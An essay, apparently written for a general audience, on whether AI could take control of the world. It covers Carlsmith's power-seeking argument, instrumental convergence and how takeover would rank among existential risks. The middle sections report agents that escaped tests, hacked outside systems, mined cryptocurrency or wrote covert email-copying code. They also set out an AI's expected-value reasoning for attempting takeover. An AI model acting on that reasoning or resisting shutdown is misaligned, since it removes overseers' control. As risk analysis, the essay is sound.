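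Developers also have less control over an AI's goals than the word "design" suggests. Grace and Young describe how developers start with a random system and repeatedly adjust it towards the behaviour they want, without understanding the mechanisms that develop inside it. Ngo therefore thinks of the score used in training as a tool for shaping an AI's motives, rather than a way to write a goal directly into the machine. No comparison with animals can establish whether training is likely to leave a system with goals that conflict with ours.

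Because AI systems learn from human writing, they may turn out much more like us than another species would. That could make them easier to understand and reason with. But humans drove the moa to extinction, so resembling us would not guarantee kindness. The resemblance might also be superficial. Carlsmith expects AIs to be "wearing human costumes", because their makers train them to seem human and because some may gain by appearing friendlier than they are.

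Being able to shape a successor in advance is still a real advantage, and the gorillas' ancestors did not have it, so the history of other species cannot show that humans will lose control to AI. It does show that a more capable group can displace another without hating it, as when farmers cleared the gorillas' forests to grow food.

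## Why more capable agents might take control

The case that AI might take control does not depend on the comparison with other species. The most detailed version comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. In outline, the argument has four steps:

1. People build AI systems that make plans to achieve goals.
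2. Some of these systems have goals their makers did not intend.
3. Power and self-preservation help with almost any goal, so the systems seek both.
4. People do not notice the problem, or cannot correct it in time.

### Systems that plan

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that give people power today, such as science, strategy, engineering, hacking and persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to represent what would happen if they gained or lost power over people. A chess program plans well but lacks the third property, because its model covers only the board.

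He contrasts such systems with technology that fails in ordinary ways. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to avoid the people cleaning it up. A capable agent whose goals conflict with ours might work against every attempt to stop it.

### How goals can go wrong

A system can end up with the wrong goal in two well-known ways. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives examples of both, although Thorstad doubts the argument as a whole. One way is *reward mis-specification*, in which developers reward something that only roughly matches what they want. For example, a simulated agent rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

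In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right, but the system learns a goal that only correlated with it during training. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to treat collecting keys as a goal too. When they placed it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

These mistakes are easy to spot in a simple game, but Richard Ngo and the philosopher Adam Bales, whose work Thorstad discusses, point out that advanced systems are much harder to interpret and that a system with unwanted goals may have reason to hide them.

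Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely but says most of it would be harmless. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument requires a system that cares so little about human disempowerment that it would accept that outcome to achieve another goal. None of the known examples of misalignment comes close to that level of indifference, and many involve very simple systems.

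Thorstad also thinks language models are less likely to make such mistakes, because they understand what people mean. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would do this. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is a good answer to the old worry that a machine would take its instructions too literally, but it is weaker evidence about how a system behaves in the middle of a long task, when no one is asking for its moral opinion.

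### Why power would be useful

Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some things would help an agent achieve a very wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Whether an AI's goal is to cure a disease, prove theorems or make money, it can usually do more with extra computers and funds, and it can do nothing once somebody has switched it off. This gives it a reason to gain resources and stay on, even if it doesn't enjoy power or fear death.

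In 2021 the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of this mathematically. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. A reward that is *t* steps away counts for γ^t of its full value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Let R(s) be the reward in state *s*, and let V(s) be the total that the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it follows the best possible plan. Power is then the average, over all the rewards the agent might turn out to have, of what it can still gain:

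Power(s) = [(1 − γ) ÷ γ] × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

The first factor stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to give an agent more power. If one state offers a copy of every option in another, then at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards favour the first state as favour the second.

Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leaves it in one final state, or carry on and choose among nine other final states. If each of the ten states is equally likely to have the highest reward, carrying on is the better choice nine times out of ten. With 99 other states, it is better 99 times out of 100. Turner and colleagues conjectured that capable agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

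Thorstad replies with an example he calls *Dreamland*, in which developers replace the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states. The agent can never leave this network, and all it can do there is count different numbers of sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there. Developers could then make AI safe just by adding such a network. If that seems absurd, because a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

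The theorem also assumes that an agent could easily have ranked its options in any other order. Thorstad considers someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. If we add blackmail and murder, most ways of ranking the four options put a crime first, but that doesn't make an ordinary person more likely to commit one. Similarly, developers don't assign an AI's values at random. The theorem gives a reason why many possible goals would favour staying switched on, but we can't use it to predict which goals training will produce.

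### How far an agent would go

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help many agents achieve their goals.
- Many agents would pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might refrain from taking control for similar reasons. The argument for expecting an AI takeover needs the third claim, and Thorstad argues that neither Turner's theorem nor the informal examples establish it.

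Even an AI with no such scruples would have to consider its chances. Carlsmith has since acknowledged that arguments about AI risk, including to some extent his own report, seldom examine the trade-offs facing an AI that is powerful but not overwhelmingly so. Suppose an AI would achieve 60 per cent of what it wants by cooperating with people, 100 per cent by taking over, and nothing if it tried and failed. If it simply maximises expected value, it will try only if its chance of success, *p*, satisfies:

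p × 100 > 60

An AI system that would get 60 per cent of what it wants by cooperating should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is better than 60 per cent. If cooperation would bring it only 5 per cent, it should try whenever its chance exceeds 5 per cent. On this reasoning, people can reduce the danger by making a takeover harder and by leaving AI systems with something to lose.

### Noticing and correcting the problem

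Carlsmith does not assume that an AI seeking power will get it. He finds it plausible that smaller failures would come first, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and that people would contain them and respond with recalls, new laws and international agreements. People have shown restraint with other technologies. Nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and hardly anyone tries to clone humans.

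He sees several ways this could fail. AI might improve so fast that people have little time to learn from early mistakes, perhaps because AI systems do much of the research. Safer systems might cost more or do less, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. And a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, because openly seeking power would not yet be worth the risk of being caught.

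### Six premises and a number

To make the argument easier to criticise, Carlsmith divided it into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
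| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage, over $1 trillion in all | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is:

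0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The result is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith called it unstable and said his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. When he used low and high figures for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith later wrote a version less than half as long for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection from Oxford University Press. When he announced it in 2023, he quoted its conclusion, which puts the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity within his lifetime above 10 per cent. Modest changes to the premises' probabilities are enough to raise the estimate from 5 per cent to that level. Raising the first to 85 per cent, the third to 55 and the fifth to 50 brings the product to about 11.5 per cent.

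The sixth premise is a value judgement, while the first five are about what will happen, and Carlsmith says he has not thought about the sixth very much. Someone who accepts his estimates for the first five but hopes that the AI systems in control would create a good future might put the sixth at 50 per cent, which would lower the product of all six to 2.7 per cent.

Some people hold such hope because they believe all sufficiently intelligent minds will come to want what is right. Carlsmith doubts this. He says that if developers program a machine to try to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win. He also limits the premise to disempowerment that people did not choose. He thinks people might one day be right to share power with AI systems, but should do so deliberately.

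### Whether the method biases the answer

Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, thinks multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to produce estimates that are too low. He calls this the *multiple stage fallacy*. One problem is that people struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have already come true and to revise their other beliefs to match.

Suppose three things have to go wrong, and each looks 50 per cent likely. Multiplying gives 12.5 per cent. But suppose all three depend on whether developers are careless, which is itself 50 per cent likely. If each failure has a 90 per cent chance with careless developers and a 10 per cent chance with careful ones, the probability of all three is:

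0.5 × 0.9^3 + 0.5 × 0.1^3 ≈ 0.365

That is almost three times as high. Carlsmith's method is formally correct, because each of his estimates is meant to assume the earlier premises, but he may not have adjusted the later estimates enough.

People may also hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90 per cent can't give all six together more than 53 per cent, however strong the evidence. Carlsmith also accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if one premise were false, for instance if somebody built such a system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, and suggests adding a percentage point or two for this.

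He tried to check for bias by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also multiply to about 5 per cent. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

There are also reasons to think the answer is too high. A short argument can hide how many things have to happen. Carlsmith's fourth premise, for example, requires a system with goals that last long enough, an opportunity to act on them, and people who have not responded adequately to earlier warnings. If each of these is 80 per cent likely given the ones before, the premise has a probability of 51 per cent instead of 65. Carlsmith also suspects that such specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and he notes that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

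The individual estimates matter more than the number of steps. Thorstad doesn't give figures, but a reader who accepted his objections might put the third premise at 5 per cent, which would reduce the total to about 0.6 per cent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares praised the report's reasoning but called its total of 5 per cent much too low.

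### What AI agents have done so far

When Carlsmith published his report in 2021, there was little direct evidence about the behavior of capable AI agents. There is more now, but it is much more informative about some of his premises than others.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, apparently to look for answers. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI first detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. Russell says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. OpenAI said that the agents had unexpectedly begun to communicate with one another, and that their actions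 were an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents from tests in which its staff had mistakenly left models connected to the internet. One model attacked a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, and deleted records. Another released harmful software that real systems installed. A third broke into unrelated accounts before stopping.

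These cases support the first premise in part. The agents worked for long periods without direction, and hacking is one of the abilities Carlsmith lists as a source of power. AI's role in AI research is more limited. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 review, finds that AI systems lack *research taste*, the ability to choose problems worth solving. But it suggests that leading laboratories already use AI to improve AI, with people directing the work. The second premise looks stronger, since companies now sell autonomous agents to businesses and the public.

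If someone treats the first two premises as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other figures, the combined probability rises from 5 per cent to about 10. It might rise further, because his hope about the third premise depended partly on developers having up to 50 years to work on it. Hubinger says that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. However, a successful break-in doesn't establish the first premise, which requires systems that outperform the best humans and understand what having power would bring them.

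The incidents bear most directly on the dispute about moral understanding. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so even though they could presumably have explained why it was wrong, just as GPT-4o could explain why giving people tumours is wrong. This weakens Thorstad's inference from what models say to what they will do, but it gives much less support to his third claim, about agents that would disempower humanity.

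None of these cases shows that a system had a lasting goal of its own or was trying to take control. The assigned task is enough to explain the attack on Hugging Face, and a human mistake exposed real businesses to Anthropic's models. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" for this reason, calling it an anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. But Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on an AI wanting power for its own sake. An agent that treats a security barrier as an obstacle to its task is a mild example of what he describes.

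Some cases have less obvious explanations. In December 2025, researchers working with an AI agent from the Chinese company Alibaba found that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an outsider, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the cause was training meant to help the model resist malicious instructions hidden in text. If so, the safety training had produced something like goal misgeneralisation.

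Counts of incidents are harder to interpret, because they would rise as more people used agents, even if each agent became safer. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, recorded an average of 11.3 reports a day of AI systems escaping control in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, the highest rate so far.

A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that standard, OpenAI lost control of its agents for some days and then regained it. Carlsmith's fifth premise is about a loss that nobody can reverse, and there are no examples of that.

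### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this whole view of AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which changed the world without becoming a rival to the people who used it. They think that both hopeful and fearful visions of AI mistakenly treat it like a separate species (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

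*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that trying to build a model that will never do harm is the wrong aim. According to Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary, the essay compares this to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad purposes. It proposes treating AI safety like computer security, where engineers keep finding and fixing particular weaknesses and never expect to finish. It argues that fears about misaligned AI assume people will let AI systems run by themselves where a mistake would be disastrous, and that people don't use technology this way when safety is critical.

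Some organisations are behaving as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Several American banks are reportedly limiting what their AI agents can access and reviewing how they would stop one. In June 2026 India's central bank published draft guidance that would require financial firms to be able to override or switch off their AI models.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. It forecasts a profound jump in AI's abilities within two to ten years, which would leave institutions little time to adapt.

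The Hugging Face incident suggests a different difficulty. The agents escaped during a test inside the company that made them, so caution among customers could not have prevented it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that containment failed, and that better containment is the kind of remedy they recommend. Their case then depends on whether developers can keep improving containment as fast as the agents improve.

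### Separate services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed another way to get most of the benefits of AI without the danger. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that people could meet their needs with many specialised AI services, each doing a limited task and then stopping. One might design a bridge, another check the design and a third estimate the cost. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including AI research, but no single system would have long-term goals for the world.

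This directly challenges Carlsmith's second premise. He gives the premise a 20 per cent chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialised systems might do the work. He also warns against assuming that a task needs an agent just because it seems to.

Since 2021 the market has moved towards agents, which save customers from having to divide up a job and pass results between programs. This shows that companies had reasons not to follow Drexler's approach, but not that the approach was impossible. The approach also relies on keeping services separate. OpenAI's agents unexpectedly started communicating during a test, which suggests that developers would have to enforce that separation.

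### Whether AI would improve itself quickly

Many accounts of an AI takeover involve an intelligence explosion, because a system that became vastly more capable within months would leave people no time to respond. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion rely on assumptions about growth that nobody has properly supported.

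One of his targets is an account by Bostrom. In it, the speed at which a system's intelligence grows depends on *optimisation power*, meaning the effort and skill that go into improving it, and *recalcitrance*, meaning how hard it is to improve:

Rate of growth = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. Let *I* start at 1 and grow by 10 per cent a year at first. Its later growth depends on recalcitrance.

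| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Rate of growth per year | Intelligence after nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Stays the same | 0.1 × I | 2.5 |
| Falls in proportion | 0.1 × I^2 | 10 |

In the first case, progress continues at a steady pace forever. In the last case, intelligence would become infinite after ten years. The formula must therefore break down before then, but intelligence would grow explosively first.

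Bostrom used the historical rate of improvement in computing to argue that recalcitrance could fall in this way. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he replies that the record suggests the opposite. Hardware has improved enormously over the past fifty years, but each improvement has added less to what machines can do, so recalcitrance seems to have been rising.

A shortage of computing power could also slow AI progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that AI research needs both thinking and computers to run experiments. If neither can replace the other, a million extra AI researchers will soon be waiting for free machines. If clever researchers can get the same results from fewer experiments, AI capabilities could keep growing, as long as the AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*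 adds that systems trained only on their own output tend to get worse.

These are strong reasons to doubt a sudden explosion, but as the same review points out, they don't rule out faster progress from AI helping human researchers. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on an explosion. A slower pace would mainly make his fifth premise less likely, because people would have longer to notice and correct failures.

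### Near-certainty and more moderate views

Yudkowsky and Soares think takeover is far more likely than any of these figures imply. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, almost literally, provided that "it" is a superintelligence made with anything like current methods.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the training of AI to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who ate energy-rich food. This gave people a liking for sweetness, and they went on to invent sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Similarly, an AI might behave well throughout its training and then, once it had many more options, pursue something its makers never thought of. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that keeping humans alive would be the best way to achieve very few such goals.

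They also stress that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but those methods have to work on a system that is strong enough, because nobody gets a second attempt if the methods fail then.

The point about testing is harder to answer, and it applies even if the chance of failure is modest. The comparison with evolution is less decisive. It gives good reason to expect some gap between what developers reward and the goals an AI acquires, but Thorstad asked how large and dangerous that gap would be. It can be small, as with people who drink diet cola but still eat. Developers can also examine a system, retrain it and test it again, whereas evolution involved no deliberate correction.

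Ngo's conclusion is weaker, since it applies only if people make no concerted effort at prevention. In his 2020 report he named four things that would affect how well people could keep control:

- how quickly AI develops
- how well people can understand what is happening inside AI systems
- whether developers restrict what the systems can do and reach
- how well companies and governments coordinate

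The probability therefore depends partly on what people choose to do, which a single figure like 5 per cent can obscure. For example, an international agreement to test systems before release would make Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises less likely, even if we learned nothing new about how AI works. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway proposed something like this, with mandatory testing and a legal ban on releasing any system that fails.

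## Where a smarter successor fits among existential risks

If an AI took control of the world, killed everyone, and went on to build its own factories and spacecraft, most people would call this human extinction. But Torres points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) that humanity would still exist in Bostrom's broad sense, which covers all Earth-originating intelligent life. In that sense, killing all eight billion people would be more like genocide than *omnicide*, the murder of everyone.

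Bostrom had a good reason for his broad definition. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he says there is no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what we have reason to value. But a definition broad enough to include descendants of a different species may also include a machine that kills its makers.

Other writers say more about what a successor must be like. Ord counts any new *moral agents* that humans give rise to, because he cares about the ability to respond to moral reasons. Greaves and MacAskill, in a definition that Torres quotes, count descendants whose *moral status* is at least comparable to ours, meaning that their interests matter about as much. A baby has moral status but isn't yet a moral agent, and an AI might have either without the other. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the term's meaning, finds no clear agreement among philosophers about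 how to use it.

A shared desire to prevent human extinction can hide a serious disagreement. Torres notes that two people may both have this goal even though one wants *Homo sapiens* to survive and the other is trying to create a species to replace it.

### Terminal and final extinction

In Salon (2023), Torres gives these possibilities separate names. *Terminal extinction* happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, and *final extinction* happens if we also leave no successors. An asteroid that killed everyone would cause both, while an AI that killed everyone and then built its own civilisation would cause only terminal extinction. Torres also describes *normative extinction*, in which our successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

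These terms help describe what someone fears, but they don't settle who counts as a successor. Bostrom says that if humans died out and another intelligent species later evolved on Earth to fill the gap, its fate would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Convergence Analysis therefore prefers to speak of humanity "or its descendants". An AI would have a connection to us that the later species lacks, because people would have built it. It is less clear whether that would make it a descendant, especially if it destroyed everything its makers cared about.

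Sienicki and Sienicki treat biological extinction as an existential catastrophe on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects. They accept that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to define continuity and might reach a different verdict. Their assumption is fairly safe for an asteroid, but people disagree about whether it holds for AI.

### Five cases

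The table applies four definitions to five possible outcomes. It assumes that the future would otherwise have been good and that an existential catastrophe must remove at least half of the future's expected value. Bostrom discusses unconscious replacement himself, but most of the other verdicts come from applying the definitions to cases their authors did not discuss in this form.

| Outcome | Extinction of *Homo sapiens* | Bostrom | Ord | Greaves |
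|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and then stops working | Yes | Catastrophe: human extinction | Catastrophe: extinction | Catastrophe |
| Unconscious AI replaces us and expands | Yes | Catastrophe: flawed realisation | Catastrophe | Catastrophe, unless the AI creates other beings with good lives |
| AI takes control but keeps humans comfortable | No | Catastrophe, unless the AI's own civilisation is good | Catastrophe, if humans can never regain control | Depends on what the future would otherwise have been worth |
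| AI replaces us with a flourishing civilisation | Yes | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe, if the successors are moral agents | Not a catastrophe, if people could expect this result |
| People willingly hand over control, step by step | No | Catastrophe only if it permanently ruins the future | Catastrophe only if it destroys humanity's potential | Catastrophe only if it greatly lowers expected value |

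All four definitions agree about an AI that kills everyone and then stops working. Taken literally, though, Bostrom's wording puts the extinction too late. The machine counts as Earth-originating intelligent life while it is running, so extinction happens only when it stops, possibly years after the last person dies.

If unconscious AI replaces us and expands, everyone dies, but Bostrom classifies the outcome as flawed realisation rather than human extinction because intelligent life survives. This can mislead readers who assume that his extinction class includes every outcome in which everyone dies. Greaves's corrected definition of extinction avoids the problem by requiring surviving life to be sentient as well as intelligent.

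In a note that credits Adam Bales, Greaves says that a takeover by unconscious AI need not be an existential catastrophe, even if humans die out, provided the AI creates large numbers of other beings with high welfare. This is an exception to the usual view that such a takeover would be an existential catastrophe.

People protect pandas, breed them and decide where they may live. An AI might keep humans in a similar way, with good food, medicine and entertainment but no say in what happens to the world. Humans would still exist, so this would not be an existential catastrophe under the species definition. Ord would consider it one because he understands humanity's potential as what all humans can achieve through their combined actions, and these humans could no longer achieve very much.

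Greaves's test depends on what the future would have been worth without the takeover. Suppose the AI keeps eight billion people comfortable for a billion years:

8 × 10^9 people × 10^9 years = 8 × 10^18 years of human life

If humanity would otherwise have stayed on Earth with the same population, a measure based on welfare might find little or no loss. But suppose there was a one in a million chance of the 10^34 years of biological human life that Bostrom estimates for a civilisation that spreads through space. That chance alone was worth an average of 10^28 years, and the comfortable humans would live less than a billionth of that. The same peaceful reserve could therefore preserve nearly all of the future's expected value or almost none of it. (This leaves out the AI's own welfare, and any value in people governing themselves.)

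If a flourishing AI civilisation replaces us, whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe under Greaves's test depends on what people could foresee. Suppose a human future is worth 100, a flourishing AI civilisation would also be worth 100, and any other AI civilisation would be worth 0. If the evidence before the takeover gives a 10 per cent chance that the AI civilisation will flourish, the takeover lowers the expected value of the future from 100 to 10 and is an existential catastrophe. It still counts as one if the AI civilisation then flourishes by luck.

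People might also hand over control willingly. Bostrom does not think that choosing a future makes it good, as his genie example shows, so a voluntary handover could still be a catastrophe. Carlsmith, by contrast, limits the last premise of his argument to disempowerment that people did not choose. Under any of the broader definitions, whether a handover is a catastrophe depends largely on whether people can take control back. A company that lets an AI manage its warehouses has not permanently lost control if its directors can replace the system next year.

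### Which civilisation exists

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that an AI that disempowers or kills humanity will probably go on to build a growing civilisation. If so, preventing an AI takeover mainly changes which civilisation exists in the distant future, and has little effect on whether one exists.

To conclude that takeover is bad in the long run, it is therefore not enough to believe that a civilisation is better than an empty universe. One must also believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. If we count only long-run value, the gain from making a disaster less likely is:

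Reduction in probability × (value of a human future − value of what would replace it)

In the table below, a human future is worth 100, and people lower the probability of each disaster by one percentage point. The figure of 75 for replacement after an asteroid strike comes from MacAskill's illustration of the chance that another species or aliens would take our place.

| What would happen otherwise | Value of what follows | Gain from prevention |
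|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone, and nobody can ever replace us | 0 | 1 |
| An asteroid kills everyone, but others may replace us | 75 | 0.25 |
| AI takes over and builds a worthless civilisation | 0 | 1 |
| AI takes over and builds a civilisation half as good as ours | 50 | 0.5 |
| AI takes over and builds a civilisation as good as ours | 100 | 0 |
| AI takes over and builds a better civilisation | 120 | −0.2 |

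An AI takeover could thus be worse than an asteroid strike, because a worthless AI civilisation might occupy the place that another species could have filled. It could also be much less bad, or even an improvement in the long run. The calculation leaves out the people alive today. If the takeover killed them all, preventing it would be very valuable even in the rows where the long-run gain from prevention is zero or negative.

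MacAskill criticises people who think that only preventing extinction can predictably improve the distant future, but treat preventing AI takeover as part of the same task. He argues that predicting an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one already involves judging the quality of the future. He sees no strong reason to allow that judgement while refusing to compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

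One possible answer is that human societies are much more like one another than any of them is like an AI civilisation. MacAskill responds that human futures probably also differ enormously in value. The answer gives people some reason to be more confident when comparing humans with AI than when comparing two countries. But it still relies on comparing civilisations, which nobody needs to do to conclude that an asteroid strike that left nothing to replace humanity would be bad.

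Whether AI takeover belongs in the same group as asteroids and pandemics depends on why someone cares about these risks. For someone who wants people to survive, or Adams's human project to continue, a deadly takeover has the same result as a deadly asteroid. For someone who cares about the total value of the distant future, an AI takeover has more in common with the lock-in of a set of values than with an asteroid. Forecasts that combine extinction with "similarly permanent" disempowerment, such as those from the AI Impacts surveys, do not show which of the two respondents expect.

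### An agent compared with an asteroid

An AI with goals could continue to act after the initial disaster, and might have reasons to stop people recovering, because a rebuilt society could switch it off, compete with it for energy, or build a rival AI. An asteroid has no goals, so it would not act against survivors after the impact, and the sky would eventually clear.

A refuge that protects people from an asteroid might therefore fail against an agent. Suppose a hidden settlement has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in any year of danger. Its chance of surviving depends on how long the danger lasts:

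Five years of darkened skies: 0.99^5 ≈ 95 per cent
Five hundred years of AI rule: 0.99^500 ≈ 0.7 per cent

An AI that improved its search methods would lower the second figure further. The same improvement could also let it destroy many refuges, whereas Rodriguez's optimism about scattered survivors depends partly on their fates being independent.

The difference matters for how people prepare. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the probability of a catastrophe, *p*, from the probability, *Q*, of avoiding every kind of permanent loss once it has happened. The risk of a permanent loss by this route is:

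p × (1 − Q)

An ordinary disaster and an AI takeover could each have a 1 per cent chance of happening (*p*) but carry different risks of permanent loss. If people had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding permanent loss in the disaster (*Q*) and a 20 per cent chance in the takeover, the risk would be 0.1 per cent from the disaster and 0.8 per cent from the takeover. Stored food and distant shelters raise *Q* for an asteroid impact. If an AI were trying to prevent recovery, it would make more sense to concentrate on lowering *p*.

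Agents may be less dangerous than other hazards in some ways. Unlike an asteroid, an AI could decide to spare people. It might accept an agreement, want so little that it has no reason to harm anyone, or value human beings for their own sake, as people value pandas. It might also need electricity and spare parts that survivors could cut off.

There is also no sharp line between agents and tools. Sienicki and Sienicki describe AI systems by their capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic competence. A system can have wide permissions but be unreliable over long tasks, or be very capable but work under close supervision. A system with hardly any autonomy can still do great harm if it helps the wrong person. Many of the reasons an AI takeover would be hard to survive apply only to systems that rank high on most of these properties.

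Some of these qualities are changing quickly, unlike the orbits of most large asteroids. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a *capability-control gap*, the difference between what AI can do and people's capacity to evaluate, monitor and interrupt it. The gap widens if AI's abilities grow faster than that capacity. The idea is only schematic, because AI's abilities and people's capacity to control it have no common unit. A wider gap may still leave people safe if their safeguards had plenty of margin to begin with.

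### How AI changes other risks

A catastrophe could involve AI without an AI taking over. If terrorists used an AI system to design a pathogen, the catastrophe could reasonably be listed under either pandemics or AI, but counting it under both would overstate the total risk.

In *The Precipice*, Ord accounts for this kind of overlap with *existential risk factors*, which raise the total risk without necessarily being existential catastrophes themselves. His example is war between great powers, which might leave billions of survivors but make people more willing to develop terrible weapons and less able to cooperate against other dangers. A *security factor* lowers the total risk. One can measure a factor's contribution by comparing the total risk with and without it.

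Suppose the risks of existential catastrophe this century are as follows, and that at most one catastrophe happens. The figures are invented.

| Cause | Without advanced AI | With advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 4% |
| Other causes apart from AI takeover | 2% | 1.5% |
| AI takeover | 0% | 3% |
| Total | 5% | 8.5% |

Here AI makes engineered pandemics more likely but helps with some other problems, perhaps by improving disaster warnings. AI adds 3.5 percentage points to the total risk, slightly more than the risk of takeover alone.

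The comparison can look very different over a longer period. Suppose that without AI the risk would stay at 5 per cent per century, while with AI it would be 8.5 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in each later one. The chances of avoiding catastrophe for ten centuries would be:

Without AI: 0.95^10 ≈ 60 per cent
With AI: 0.915 × 0.999^9 ≈ 91 per cent

AI could raise the risk now and still lower it overall. But if the risk stayed at 8.5 per cent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be only 41 per cent. The case for AI as a security factor depends almost entirely on the later safety. Even if that safety is likely, it isn't a reason to build AI quickly, since people might get the same protection later from a system they understood better.

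### Sudden and gradual loss

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates *decisive* from *accumulative* risks. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a superintelligence taking over the world. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption build up and reinforce one another, weakening a society until an event it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. This could happen without a superintelligence, and none of the earlier harms would have looked existential at the time.

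*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a gradual loss of human influence that need not end in a sudden collapse. People influence economies, governments and cultures partly through deliberate choices, such as how to vote or what to buy, but much of their influence comes from being needed. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. The paper argues that if AI can do all this more cheaply, these institutions will have less reason to serve human interests.

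For example, suppose taxes on human work provide half of a government's revenue:

1. Firms replace employees with AI because their competitors do. Each year, people lose a tenth of the paid work they still have.
2. After 20 years, about 12 per cent of the original work is left. If taxes on AI companies make up the lost revenue, human work now provides only about 6 per cent of the total.
3. A general strike, which once threatened half of the government's income, has become a minor problem. AI systems also do most of the work of the police, the army and the civil service, so officials can ignore protests more easily.
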